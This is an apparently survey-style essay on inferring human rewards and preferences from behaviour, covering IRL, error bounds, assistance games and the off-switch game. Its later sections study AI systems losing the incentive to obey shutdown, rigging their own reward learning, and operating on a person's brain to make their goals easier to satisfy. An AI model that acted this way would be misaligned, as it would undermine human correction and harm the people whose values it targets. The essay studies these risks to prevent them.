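Regret could distinguish explanations that fit the same behaviour. If the person with the alarm regrets lying in, a learner that treats regret as a reliable sign of what people want will infer that they wanted to get up early. If they regret setting the alarm, it will infer that they wanted to lie in. People also express regret all the time, so observing it requires no laboratory or simulator.

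But regret can be mistaken too. People regret sensible bets they lost and insurance they never needed, and they sometimes express regret only to be polite. A learner that took every expression of regret at face value would advise people not to insure their homes. To avoid this, it would need another normative assumption about which regrets to believe. Observing more behaviour can't supply that assumption, because expressing regret, like complaining about getting up late, is itself behaviour.

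### Building a utility function out of thoughts

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong goes further and tries to combine a person's preferences into a utility function. He starts from comparisons people make in their minds, such as picturing two situations and feeling that one is better. He calls these partial preferences, because each concerns only a few features of the world and takes the rest for granted. A system could find more by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It would then weight and combine the preferences, taking into account what the person would like their preferences to be.

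In the alarm example, suppose the evening thought that it would be good to get up early has a strength of 3, and the morning thought that it would be good to stay in bed has a strength of 4. Together, they favour staying in bed. But if the person also wishes they cared less about comfort in the morning, the system might halve the weight of the morning thought, and the total would then favour getting up.

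This uses information that a policy does not contain, so it gets around the theorem. It also does not assume that people already have consistent preferences. Armstrong seeks an adequate utility function and does not claim that only one is correct.

The main difficulty is that the result can depend on the rules for combining preferences. Reducing the morning thought by a fifth instead of a half would leave it at 3.2, and the person would stay in bed. No observation shows which reduction is right. The person's own views could help, but a system would then need a rule for weighing those views against their other preferences. The system would also have to identify the thoughts, which brings back the problems of interpreting brain activity and deciding when to believe what people say.

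Many reasonable rules could plausibly lead to similar results for strong and widely shared preferences, such as avoiding severe pain. Similar results are less plausible for conflicts that people find hard, where a small change in the weights reverses the answer.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a good account of someone's observed preferences will leave gaps, because nobody has faced every choice. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argued in 2025 that human values have a rational structure, and that this structure makes it possible to infer unobserved values from observed ones.

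Suppose someone values their job mainly because it lets them spend the afternoons with their children. Without ever seeing them turn down a promotion, we could infer that they would probably dislike one that required working late and would value a shorter journey home. An unstructured list of past choices would not support these inferences. If values generally depend on one another in this way, a learner would need to observe far fewer choices than there are things to value.

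However, a learner cannot work out which values a person has just from knowing how values fit together. Someone who wanted to avoid their children would have reason to welcome the late shifts and the long journey, and these values fit together just as well. Reversing every reward preserves all the relations between means and ends, so the learner still needs to know some of the person's values from another source. A person's values may also conflict, and a learner that assumes they form a rational whole might dismiss a real conflict as a mistake or invent another value to reconcile the two sides.

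The argument is therefore more useful for extending a partly correct account of someone's values than for finding one. Combined with correctly labelled examples, it might make up for some of the missing labels.

### What behaviour could reveal about each assumption

| Method | Assumption it adds | Result so far | Could behaviour alone show that the assumption is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the planner from known rewards | Researchers know what people want in some tasks, and people plan the same way in others | 90% of the available reward, in simulation | No. If every known reward had the wrong sign, the predictions could be just as good |
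| Learning the planner from a near-optimal start | People are close to optimal | 86% of the available reward, in simulation | No. Without the near-optimal start, the model predicted better but its rewards were almost useless |
| Learning rewards directly from labelled cases | The labels are right, and people behave as they did in training | 82% of the distance to the goal from gestures, against 90% with the true rewards | Partly. A change in behaviour may be visible, but wrong labels are not |
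| Limits on people's shortfalls | Nobody falls short by more than the declared amount | Shortfall of 0.043 on a grid, against 0.550 for maximum entropy | No. A constant reward function satisfies every limit |
| Foresight that varies | People look a limited and changing number of steps ahead | 65% and 72% of human actions predicted, against 55% and 63% | Partly. Poor predictions count against it, but good ones do not confirm the rewards |
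| A person who is still learning | Their estimates approach the truth | Theorems only | Partly. Choices may never settle, but settled choices can rest on a false belief |
| Forced failures | The person wants success and fits one of two given models | 16 to 27 rounds to detect an extreme bias, in simulation | No. Continuing after failures may also show that they like the option |
| Trusting regret | Regret marks a mistake | A proposal | No. Regret is also behaviour |
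| Combining partial preferences | Thoughts reveal preferences, and the rules for combining them are right | A proposal | No. Different rules fit the same behaviour |
| Inferring values from other values | Values have a rational structure | A philosophical argument | Hardly. Another value can usually explain an apparent conflict |

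## What happens when an inferred reward is optimised over the long term

If one of these methods produces a reward function that is almost right, the harm done by the remaining error depends on how long a system optimises that function and what situations it reaches by doing so.

### How small errors add up

Let R be the true reward function and R_h the inferred one, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every action in every state. Over a whole history, the discounted errors come to at most

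ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

so R_h can overrate or underrate any policy by no more than this. In the worst case, it overrates a bad policy by the full amount and underrates the best policy by the full amount. A system that maximises R_h therefore has a regret of at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

| Discount factor | Largest regret | Largest possible total reward |
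|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 1,000 |

Regret grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but so does the total reward, and regret is never more than 2% of that total. A long horizon alone does not lead to disaster if the error is small everywhere.

A long horizon gives small, lasting errors more weight against large, immediate losses. Suppose R_h overrates some way of life by 0.01 at every step. Because of this error, a system with γ = 0.9 would sacrifice at most 0.1 of immediate reward to bring that way of life about. With γ = 0.999, it would sacrifice up to 10, which is as much as the reward from ten perfect steps.

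### States where nobody was observed

The bound assumes a small error in every state, but a learner can at best have a small average error in the states it has data on. Call this average δ, and let d be the share of the data that comes from the rarest action in the rarest state. An error there barely affects the average, so ε could be as large as δ/d, and the guarantee weakens to

regret ≤ 2δ/(d(1 − γ))

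If people spend one step in 10,000 in a state worth 0, and R_h assigns that state a value of 1 but is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.0001. A system that can stay in that state forever may well do so, and it will then earn no true reward. If the data don't include the state, d is zero and there is no guarantee.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. They also showed that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the new policy close to an old one, as is common in training language models.

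Experiments have also found that some learned rewards work only for the agent trained alongside them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned reward functions to train new policies from random starting points, and found that this could fail. Much of the earlier work had tested such rewards only on the original agent.

A system that is much better than people at getting what they want will often reach states that people never reached. Human behaviour therefore provides the least data about the states where such a system would spend much of its time.

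### A reward function that leaves out friends

Someone has 60 free hours a week and spends 30 on extra work, 10 on exercise and, at weekends, 20 with friends. The value of each activity to them is the square root of the hours they spend on it, so they would be better off with more exercise and less work. The office and the gym are closed at weekends, and the learner assumes that this is the only reason they see friends then. It correctly infers the value of work and exercise but gives time with friends a value of zero.

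| | Work | Exercise | Friends | Value by inferred reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system acts | 30 | 10 | 20 | 8.64 | 13.11 |
| After it rearranges weekdays | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| After it makes weekends available | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10.95 | 10.95 |

At first the system can change only the person's weekdays, and its advice makes them better off. Then it finds them online work and a home gym, and they end up worse off than before they had any help. The reward function is equally wrong throughout, but the error does no harm until the system can act on it, so the good weekday results don't reveal it.

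In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which optimising any reward function that omits one thing people care about leads to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that this result covers only one kind of error. A reward function might include everything people care about but be too simple in other ways. The paper's own results cover some of these cases.

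### How close is close enough?

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who test an agent's value function g and release the agent if g is close enough to the human value function f. A number k measures the agent's power to optimise. At k = 0 the agent changes nothing, and as k grows, the world becomes more likely to end up in the states where g is highest. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

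In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, values run from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states on which f and g disagree. If people consider no state perfect, the test excludes every catastrophic g only if it allows no disagreement. Even if g is wrong about only one state, it could give the worst state a value of 1, and optimising g would then lead to that state.

One example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People rate three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent that gives the first three the same ratings but rates the collision at 1 passes any test that allows one error in four. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a test would have to allow less than one error in a million to catch a single wrong rating.

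The result is less bleak if people consider many states perfect. A catastrophic g then has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, provided that f takes at least three different values. If 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a test that allows errors on up to 10% of states is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic g.

Cross and colleagues also consider worlds that vary continuously. They prove that if the test tolerates any disagreement, however small or rare, some catastrophic g will pass it. To construct one, they take f and add a spike at the worst state, thin enough for the test to miss.

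These theorems show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need the probability of each g. They suggest a simplicity prior, but the probabilities it assigns would depend on the choice of programming language, as they did for planners.

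The theorems also concern unlimited power. Suppose there are a million equally likely states. The agent correctly rates all but one of them at 0.9, and rates the last at 1 although it is worth 0. One of the optimisers in the paper multiplies the probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's rating and k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales. The probability of the bad state is 0.015% at k = 50, about 50% at k = 138 and 99.8% at k = 200. An agent could therefore be safe for a long time and become dangerous only as its power grew.

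A more realistic model answers Neth's objection. In it, the agent cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each thing, but may trade them off at different rates than people do. Optimising a value function that meets these conditions can reduce human value to some level η or below exactly when there is a Pareto-optimal outcome that people value that little. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nothing can improve without something else getting worse.) For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

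The harm depends on how wrong the inferred trade-off is. If the learner in the earlier example gave friends a tenth of their true weight, the system would leave the person 18 minutes a week for friends, and the true value would fall from the original 13.11 to 11.47. At half the true weight, it would be 12.91, still slightly below the original. But if the learner undervalued friends by only a fifth, the true value would rise to 13.35, so in this example at least, the person can still end up better off when the inferred reward is somewhat wrong.

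### When the system can change what it learns

So far the system has learned first and acted later. If it learns while acting, it can affect the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as their reward function. The banker reward function gives 10 for becoming a banker, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for becoming a doctor.

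If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", an agent that maximises whatever reward it ends up with asks the mother. It asks her even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, because the 9 it gets after the penalty is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Asking her is worse than asking the father by either reward function, so the agent accepts a guaranteed loss to learn the reward that is easier to satisfy.

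Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy changes the reward function it expects to learn. In one of their simulations, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asks, however, it weights the banker and doctor reward functions equally, so it never asks and goes straight for the banker's money. It earns 4.9 under that equal weighting but loses 0.1 under the doctor's reward function, when it could have earned 0.9.

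A learning process can still go wrong when its average outcome does not depend on the agent's policy. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the reward. White's victory and black's victory remain equally likely to become its goal, but after reversing the reward it only has to lose, which is much easier than winning. To prevent this, the learning process has to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change.

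A system that learned from people's behaviour could influence what it learns by changing them. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, a post, describes a system that could operate on someone's brain to make them pursue a goal that is easy to satisfy. On one theory, the operation overrides what the person wants. On another, if the operation takes place, the person wanted the new goal all along. Suppose the second theory has a probability of one in a million and the person's ordinary wants are worth at most 100. A system that maximises expected value will operate if the new goal could be worth more than 100 million. Dividing each candidate reward by its own maximum would remove the incentive in this case, though the post leaves open whether this would always work.

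Armstrong, Leike and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the agent learns what the evidence would have been if it had followed some fixed policy. For example, the agent could maximise the reward that someone would have written down if nobody had switched it on. It could still write its own message, but that message would not be evidence of what the person would have written.

Behaviour recorded before the system existed has the same advantage, but it comes from the world as it was then, so using it makes the problem of unfamiliar states worse. The remedy also makes correction harder. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Its designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance.

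### Acting on several candidate rewards

A system could keep all the plausible reward functions and choose a policy that does reasonably well under each, rather than optimising only one. Maximising the expected reward across them is not enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a system cannot learn more about its reward, maximising the expected reward makes it behave exactly as if it were certain of the average reward function.

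Suppose the learner in the earlier example considers two reward functions equally likely, one that gives friends their full weight and one that gives them none. If the system optimises the average of the two, friends get half their true weight, and it cuts time with them to under seven hours a week. A more cautious system could calculate how much each plan improves on the person's present life under each function, score the plan by the smaller improvement, and choose the plan with the highest score. That plan is 20 hours for each activity, an improvement of 0.30 under both functions. It also happens to be the best plan under the person's true reward function.

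This works because one of the candidates is the true reward function and the other does not contradict it too badly. If the system also considered the negative of each candidate, any gain under one candidate would be a loss under another, and the cautious choice would be to change nothing. An earlier theorem showed that when every reward function is possible, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Caution therefore reduces the harm from uncertainty only after somebody has narrowed down the candidates.

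Cross and colleagues favour limiting the optimisation itself. They cite Taylor's 2016 proposal for quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-rated fraction of actions instead of always taking the top one. If one of a million actions is terrible but has the highest rating, a quantilizer that draws from the best-rated 1% has a one in 10,000 chance of taking it. This protection weakens over a long period, because the chance of taking the terrible action at least once rises to 63% after 10,000 independent choices of this kind.

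### Staying uncertain and deferring

Another response is to keep the person involved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, so it can learn that someone wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

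Since both players benefit when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Making two paperclips gives the human the most value before the robot's turn. But if the robot started out treating every preference as equally likely, and assumes the human was only maximising that immediate value, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 but show that they have no strong preference, and the robot can then make 50 of each, worth 50. An ordinary IRL algorithm would misread this signal, because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

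The off-switch game shows why uncertainty can lead a robot to defer. The robot has a plan and can carry it out, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. On average,

acting is worth 10(2p − 1), and waiting is worth 10(p − e)

With p = 0.7 and a person who never errs, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. In general, the robot should wait and let the person decide when e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, where deferring to the child would be wrong.

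A robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. At p = 0.99, it should ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. This makes sense if its confidence is justified. But a wrong model can also make a robot confident, as happened with the learner that assumed steady discounting, and the robot would then see almost no reason to let a fallible person stop it.

### What a wrong model does to deference

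*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and decides whether to obey. If its model of those preferences is correct, a robot that sometimes disobeys an imperfect person can do better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out features the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and sometimes does worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than necessary, but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

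They also propose a warning sign that the robot's model is wrong. With the right features, a robot that uses the best-fitting reward function can nearly always explain a single order taken alone. The robot can therefore obey the first ten orders and check whether its model could have explained each one. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when the features were complete. But it would not detect the hyperbolic discounter, because some reward function explains all of that person's choices.

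Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which mistakes in the robot's set of possible reward functions remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues for systems that would obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. This would help because an off switch is most needed when another part of the design has failed.

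Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational person, an assistant may not defer to that person if each has information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code is for. The table shows what happens if the code runs.

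| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 under the best arrangement, in which the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. An assistant that knows far more than the person could therefore have good reasons not to ask, and the person might find it hard to tell whether it had such reasons or a wrong reward function.

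### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant had to infer the plan of the house from what the person built. In a test with real players, it significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert.

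The researchers also compared models of the human player. One that approximates Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions much worse than models that imitated recorded play, with a cross-entropy of 12.2 against about 2 (lower is better). The Boltzmann-like player completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation with planning.

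This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a fairly complex task. But the researchers knew the goal behind every action used to fit the human models, because they had given the players a blueprint. The experiment therefore relied on known rewards, as some methods for learning a planner do, and nobody has a complete description of what a person wants from life.

Planning is also still hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version of the problem in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly. These algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for problems in which the robot can resolve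 its uncertainty in a single step, but a robot is unlikely to be able to learn what someone wants over a lifetime in one step.

### Short tasks that people can review

The remaining option is to use inferred rewards only for limited tasks and let people check the results. If a task takes 20 steps and the inferred reward is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the loss is at most 0.4. A short task is also likely to stay closer to familiar states, and any unfamiliar ones it reaches provide new data before the next task begins. After one weekend without friends, the person in the earlier example could complain, and the learner could correct its mistake.

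Short tasks also weaken the incentive to influence learning. A system whose objective covers only the present task gains nothing by changing what the person will want next week. Its designers have to make sure that the objective excludes later tasks, because including them would give the system a long horizon.

Review works best for harm that appears quickly and that people recognise. If the system cut a person's time with friends by one more hour each month, no single change might seem worth a complaint, but after 20 months no time with friends would be left. People would also most want help with long-term effects like this, since they are hard to notice unaided. Restricting a system to short tasks makes it safer partly because the system no longer tries to manage these effects.

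## Whether people have a utility function to be found

Every theorem and simulation so far has assumed that the person has a true reward function. Programmers write one for a simulated person, but real people may not have one. Christiano accepts that cognitive science may show that the question of what someone wants is ill-defined.

### Two buttons and a switch

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with an agent whose entire algorithm is known. The agent can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outside observer controls a switch, X. The agent starts by pressing B(0), moves to the other button each time the observer presses X, and shuts down after a large number of turns. This algorithm is consistent with three plausible accounts of what the agent wants.

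| What the agent wants | What X does to it | Human counterpart | How a system could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses of B(0) | Overrides it | Coercive brain surgery | Press B(0) and guard the switch |
| Presses of B(1) | Releases it | Escape from annoying social obligations | Press B(1) from the start |
| Presses of whichever button X selects | Changes what it wants | A change in what gives it pleasure | Follow the switch |

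The impossibility theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine a person's utility function, but it leaves open whether knowing their internal algorithm could. That knowledge might be enough for the poker player, whose algorithm estimates her chance of winning. This agent's algorithm contains no estimates and compares no outcomes, so someone who knows all of it still can't choose between the three rows.

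One commenter replies that the question does not apply, just as nobody asks what a pen prefers when someone presses a button to retract its tip and it stops leaving marks. Another points out that even a thermostat has more of a goal than this agent, because it measures the temperature and acts to change it. Armstrong answers that many human values, especially unexamined ones, resemble the agent because considerations that may or may not be relevant push them one way or the other.

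A further reply in the same discussion suggests that a reward function properly applies to anything that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that scores highest, as a chess program does. Even then, its real goal may be unclear. In Armstrong's example, a chess program that protects its bishops may be built to keep them, or it may be built to win but overrate bishops because of a programming error.

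### Inferring a goal from a plan

People predict the consequences of their actions at least some of the time, and an observer can often tell what they are trying to do even when they fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for inferring people's goals, even from failed attempts.

Their model of a person has a goal g and limited patience for planning. Whenever it needs a plan, it draws a random budget for the number of states it will consider, then searches outwards from its present state. It is more likely to explore states with a low value of

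f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c is the cost of reaching state s and h is a rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal. When the budget runs out, the model carries out the partial plan it has. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

The observer's algorithm maintains many guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's actions have gone beyond it. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the latest move, drops unlikely ones, and sometimes brings back a goal it had dropped. In one maze, an agent who wants a blue gem uses its first key on a nearby door without realising that it needs two other keys to get through. The agent can never reach the gem, but the algorithm correctly infers that the gem was its goal.

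The researchers tested the algorithm in four simulated domains. The table shows how often, three-quarters of the way through each episode, the algorithm assigned the highest probability to the true goal.

| Domain | Possible goals | Inverse planning | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model shown the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
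| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The Boltzmann model failed in the larger domains mainly because working out the best policy for every goal beforehand took too much computation. Giving the model the routes in advance removed most of this difficulty, but no real observer could have that information. Even with this help, it assigned the true goal a lower probability than inverse planning did in every domain except the taxi domain.

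Some of the test routes came from the same planning model that the algorithm assumes, which makes the test easier. But the algorithm also identified the goal from routes by five human players in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% with the blocks. Its guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

### What the goal leaves out

The algorithm returns the goal of the current plan, such as getting the blue gem. This is enough to warn someone who is about to waste a key, but it gives little information about how much the goal matters.

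Suppose a woman is saving for the deposit on a flat. An observer could infer her goal from her monthly transfers and the holidays she turns down. Her best savings plan loses her 10 units of enjoyment, and the next best loses her 12. She will follow the best plan whether the flat is worth 11 units to her or 1,000, because its worth doesn't affect how much enjoyment each plan loses her. Now her brother asks for the money to save his business, and helping him would be worth 50 units to her. She should help him if the flat is worth 11 and keep saving if it is worth 1,000, but her behaviour so far is consistent with either value.

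We also can't tell from the goal when she should give it up. She may want the flat only to live near her mother, in which case she no longer needs the deposit if her mother moves away. A system that treated the deposit as her final goal would still have her save for it, and one that inferred a reward for every pound saved would have her save for the rest of her life. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix means with ends in this way, because they reflect people's beliefs about how to achieve their goals as well as the goals themselves.

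Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm treats goals as final and chooses them from a short list. They propose modelling hierarchies of goals instead, which would let an observer work back from the deposit to the flat and from the flat to the mother. But the woman may also care about her independence, and the observer would need to know how she weighs it against being near her family, which she may not know herself.

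### Incomplete and constructed preferences

A person may sometimes have no preference between two options to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. These options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better and the two are not equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap.

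A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Let a be emigrating, a⁺ emigrating with an extra £100, and b staying. The person prefers a⁺ to a but can't rank either of them against b. A utility function u gives every option a number, so if neither a nor b is better, u(a) = u(b). For the same reason, u(a⁺) = u(b). But then u(a⁺) = u(a), which contradicts the preference for the extra £100, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

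An IRL algorithm would produce a utility function anyway. If half of the people in this position emigrate, a Boltzmann model infers that the options are equally good, and a system that relied on it would decide whether someone gives up their political freedom on the basis of £100. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. One alternative they suggest is to give each option several numbers, one for each kind of value. If an option counts as better only when it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one, a⁺ is better than a, but neither is better than b.

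They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they decide. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then acts. The weighing depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. Someone who sees only the final choice may not be able to tell how the person would weigh the same values in a new situation.

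A person can construct their preferences while choosing and still have a utility function. A calculator constructs each answer when someone presses its keys, but it computes a fixed function. If a person always weighed freedom against security in the same way, an observer might be able to recover the weights. The observer cannot recover them if they depend on how someone describes the options, or if the person has no weights until forced to choose.

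The weights can also change permanently. Someone who emigrates may gradually stop caring about politics and end up glad of a life they would once have rejected. All three readings of Armstrong's switch are possible here. Living abroad may have overridden what they wanted, released a wish for a quieter life, or changed what was good for them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think better models of human error are possible. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and computing power, so that a habit, for example, is a way to avoid the effort of planning. This assumption counts against theories in which people work hard to get what they don't want, so they hope it will get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem shows is needed. However, most analyses of this sort still assume that the person has a utility function,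 so they can't show that one exists.

The paper accepts that utility functions can be useful approximations, but it recommends learned rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. It argues that a general assistant should instead follow agreed standards for what a good assistant does.

### Desires and the brain's rewards

If preferences are unstable, something more stable may lie beneath them. Neuroscientists use reinforcement learning to explain how animals learn what to value. After an animal moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the value of s changes by

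δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

De Font-Reaulx's 2026 slides give the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese, for a reward of 1. If neither state had any value before, δ is 1, and the sound becomes valuable to the mouse because it predicts cheese.

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, uses the term "reward function" for a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of this learning. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewards, and injury is a negative reward. Books and particular friendships are not rewards, because people have to learn to value them. Finding someone's reward function would therefore not be enough to work out whom they love or what they like to read.

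Butlin asks whether a life that scored highly by this function would be good for the person. It might contain plenty of food, real friendships and little pain. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers claim, the life would also contain knowledge and skill. But organisms generate their reward signals internally, so brain stimulation might produce a high score without any of these things. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of how they choose, they might have no reward function at all.

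Some philosophers see a closer connection between desire and reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) proposes that a person desires something, roughly, when their brain's reward system predicts that it will be rewarding. De Font-Reaulx describes a view on which people get reward directly from achieving goals they acquire during their lives, such as fairness or their children's well-being. If that is right, the brain's rewards reflect much more of what people care about, but they would also change as people acquired new goals, so they could not provide a fixed R.

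### Ranking options without a utility function

Economists often have to judge policies for people whose own choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do this without assuming that the person has any underlying objective. They write x P\* y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of when they choose or how the options are presented.

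The hyperbolic discounter chose 10 immediately over 15 one step later, but chose to wait when both were five steps further away, so P\* doesn't rank these two rewards. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the choice made in advance and others the one made on the spot, and that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". If the later reward were 25, this person would wait in both cases, since even one step away it would be worth 12.5 to them, so P\* ranks 25 above 10.

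Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* has no cycles, so any finite set of options includes at least one that no other option beats. P\* also makes as many distinctions as possible without ever overruling a choice. Because it never overrules a choice, there is a limit to what a system could do with it. If someone has always saved 5% when they could have saved 9.5%, P\* ranks 5% above 9.5%, even if they are impatient.

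The word "never" is also a problem because someone who chooses with random noise will eventually choose almost everything. P\* will then rank almost nothing unless an analyst first excludes the slips. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, but deciding which choices to exclude again requires a judgement about what counts as a mistake.

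An incomplete ranking can also cause mistakes when a system makes many decisions. If the system treats every swap between unranked options as harmless, it could move the emigrant from a⁺ to b and then from b to a, leaving them £100 worse off. It could prevent this by recording the options it has given up and rejecting any option worse than one of them.

### Using mistakes to infer preferences

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that choices alone can't reveal what is good even for a perfectly rational person. In their extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option:

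u(death | only death) > u(cake | cake or death) > u(death | cake or death)

A person could want death only when they have no way to avoid it. No choice can reveal this preference, because they would avoid death whenever they had the choice. Common sense rules the preference out, but it is less help with someone who always shares when asked. They may enjoy giving, or they may feel guilty and wish that nobody had asked.

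Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that economists should state their extra assumptions openly, and they show how much can be inferred with them. In their example, a woman bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she bets on heads in the same way, and with no previous flips she takes the bets with the higher total payout. If money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

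The same woman then bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. The second bet is better whichever fruit she likes more, because the coin is fair. But an observer who knows that she mistakenly expects tails can infer from her choice that she likes oranges more. If she thinks tails has a 70% chance, and each extra piece of either fruit is worth as much to her as the last, an orange must be worth more than about 1.8 apples.

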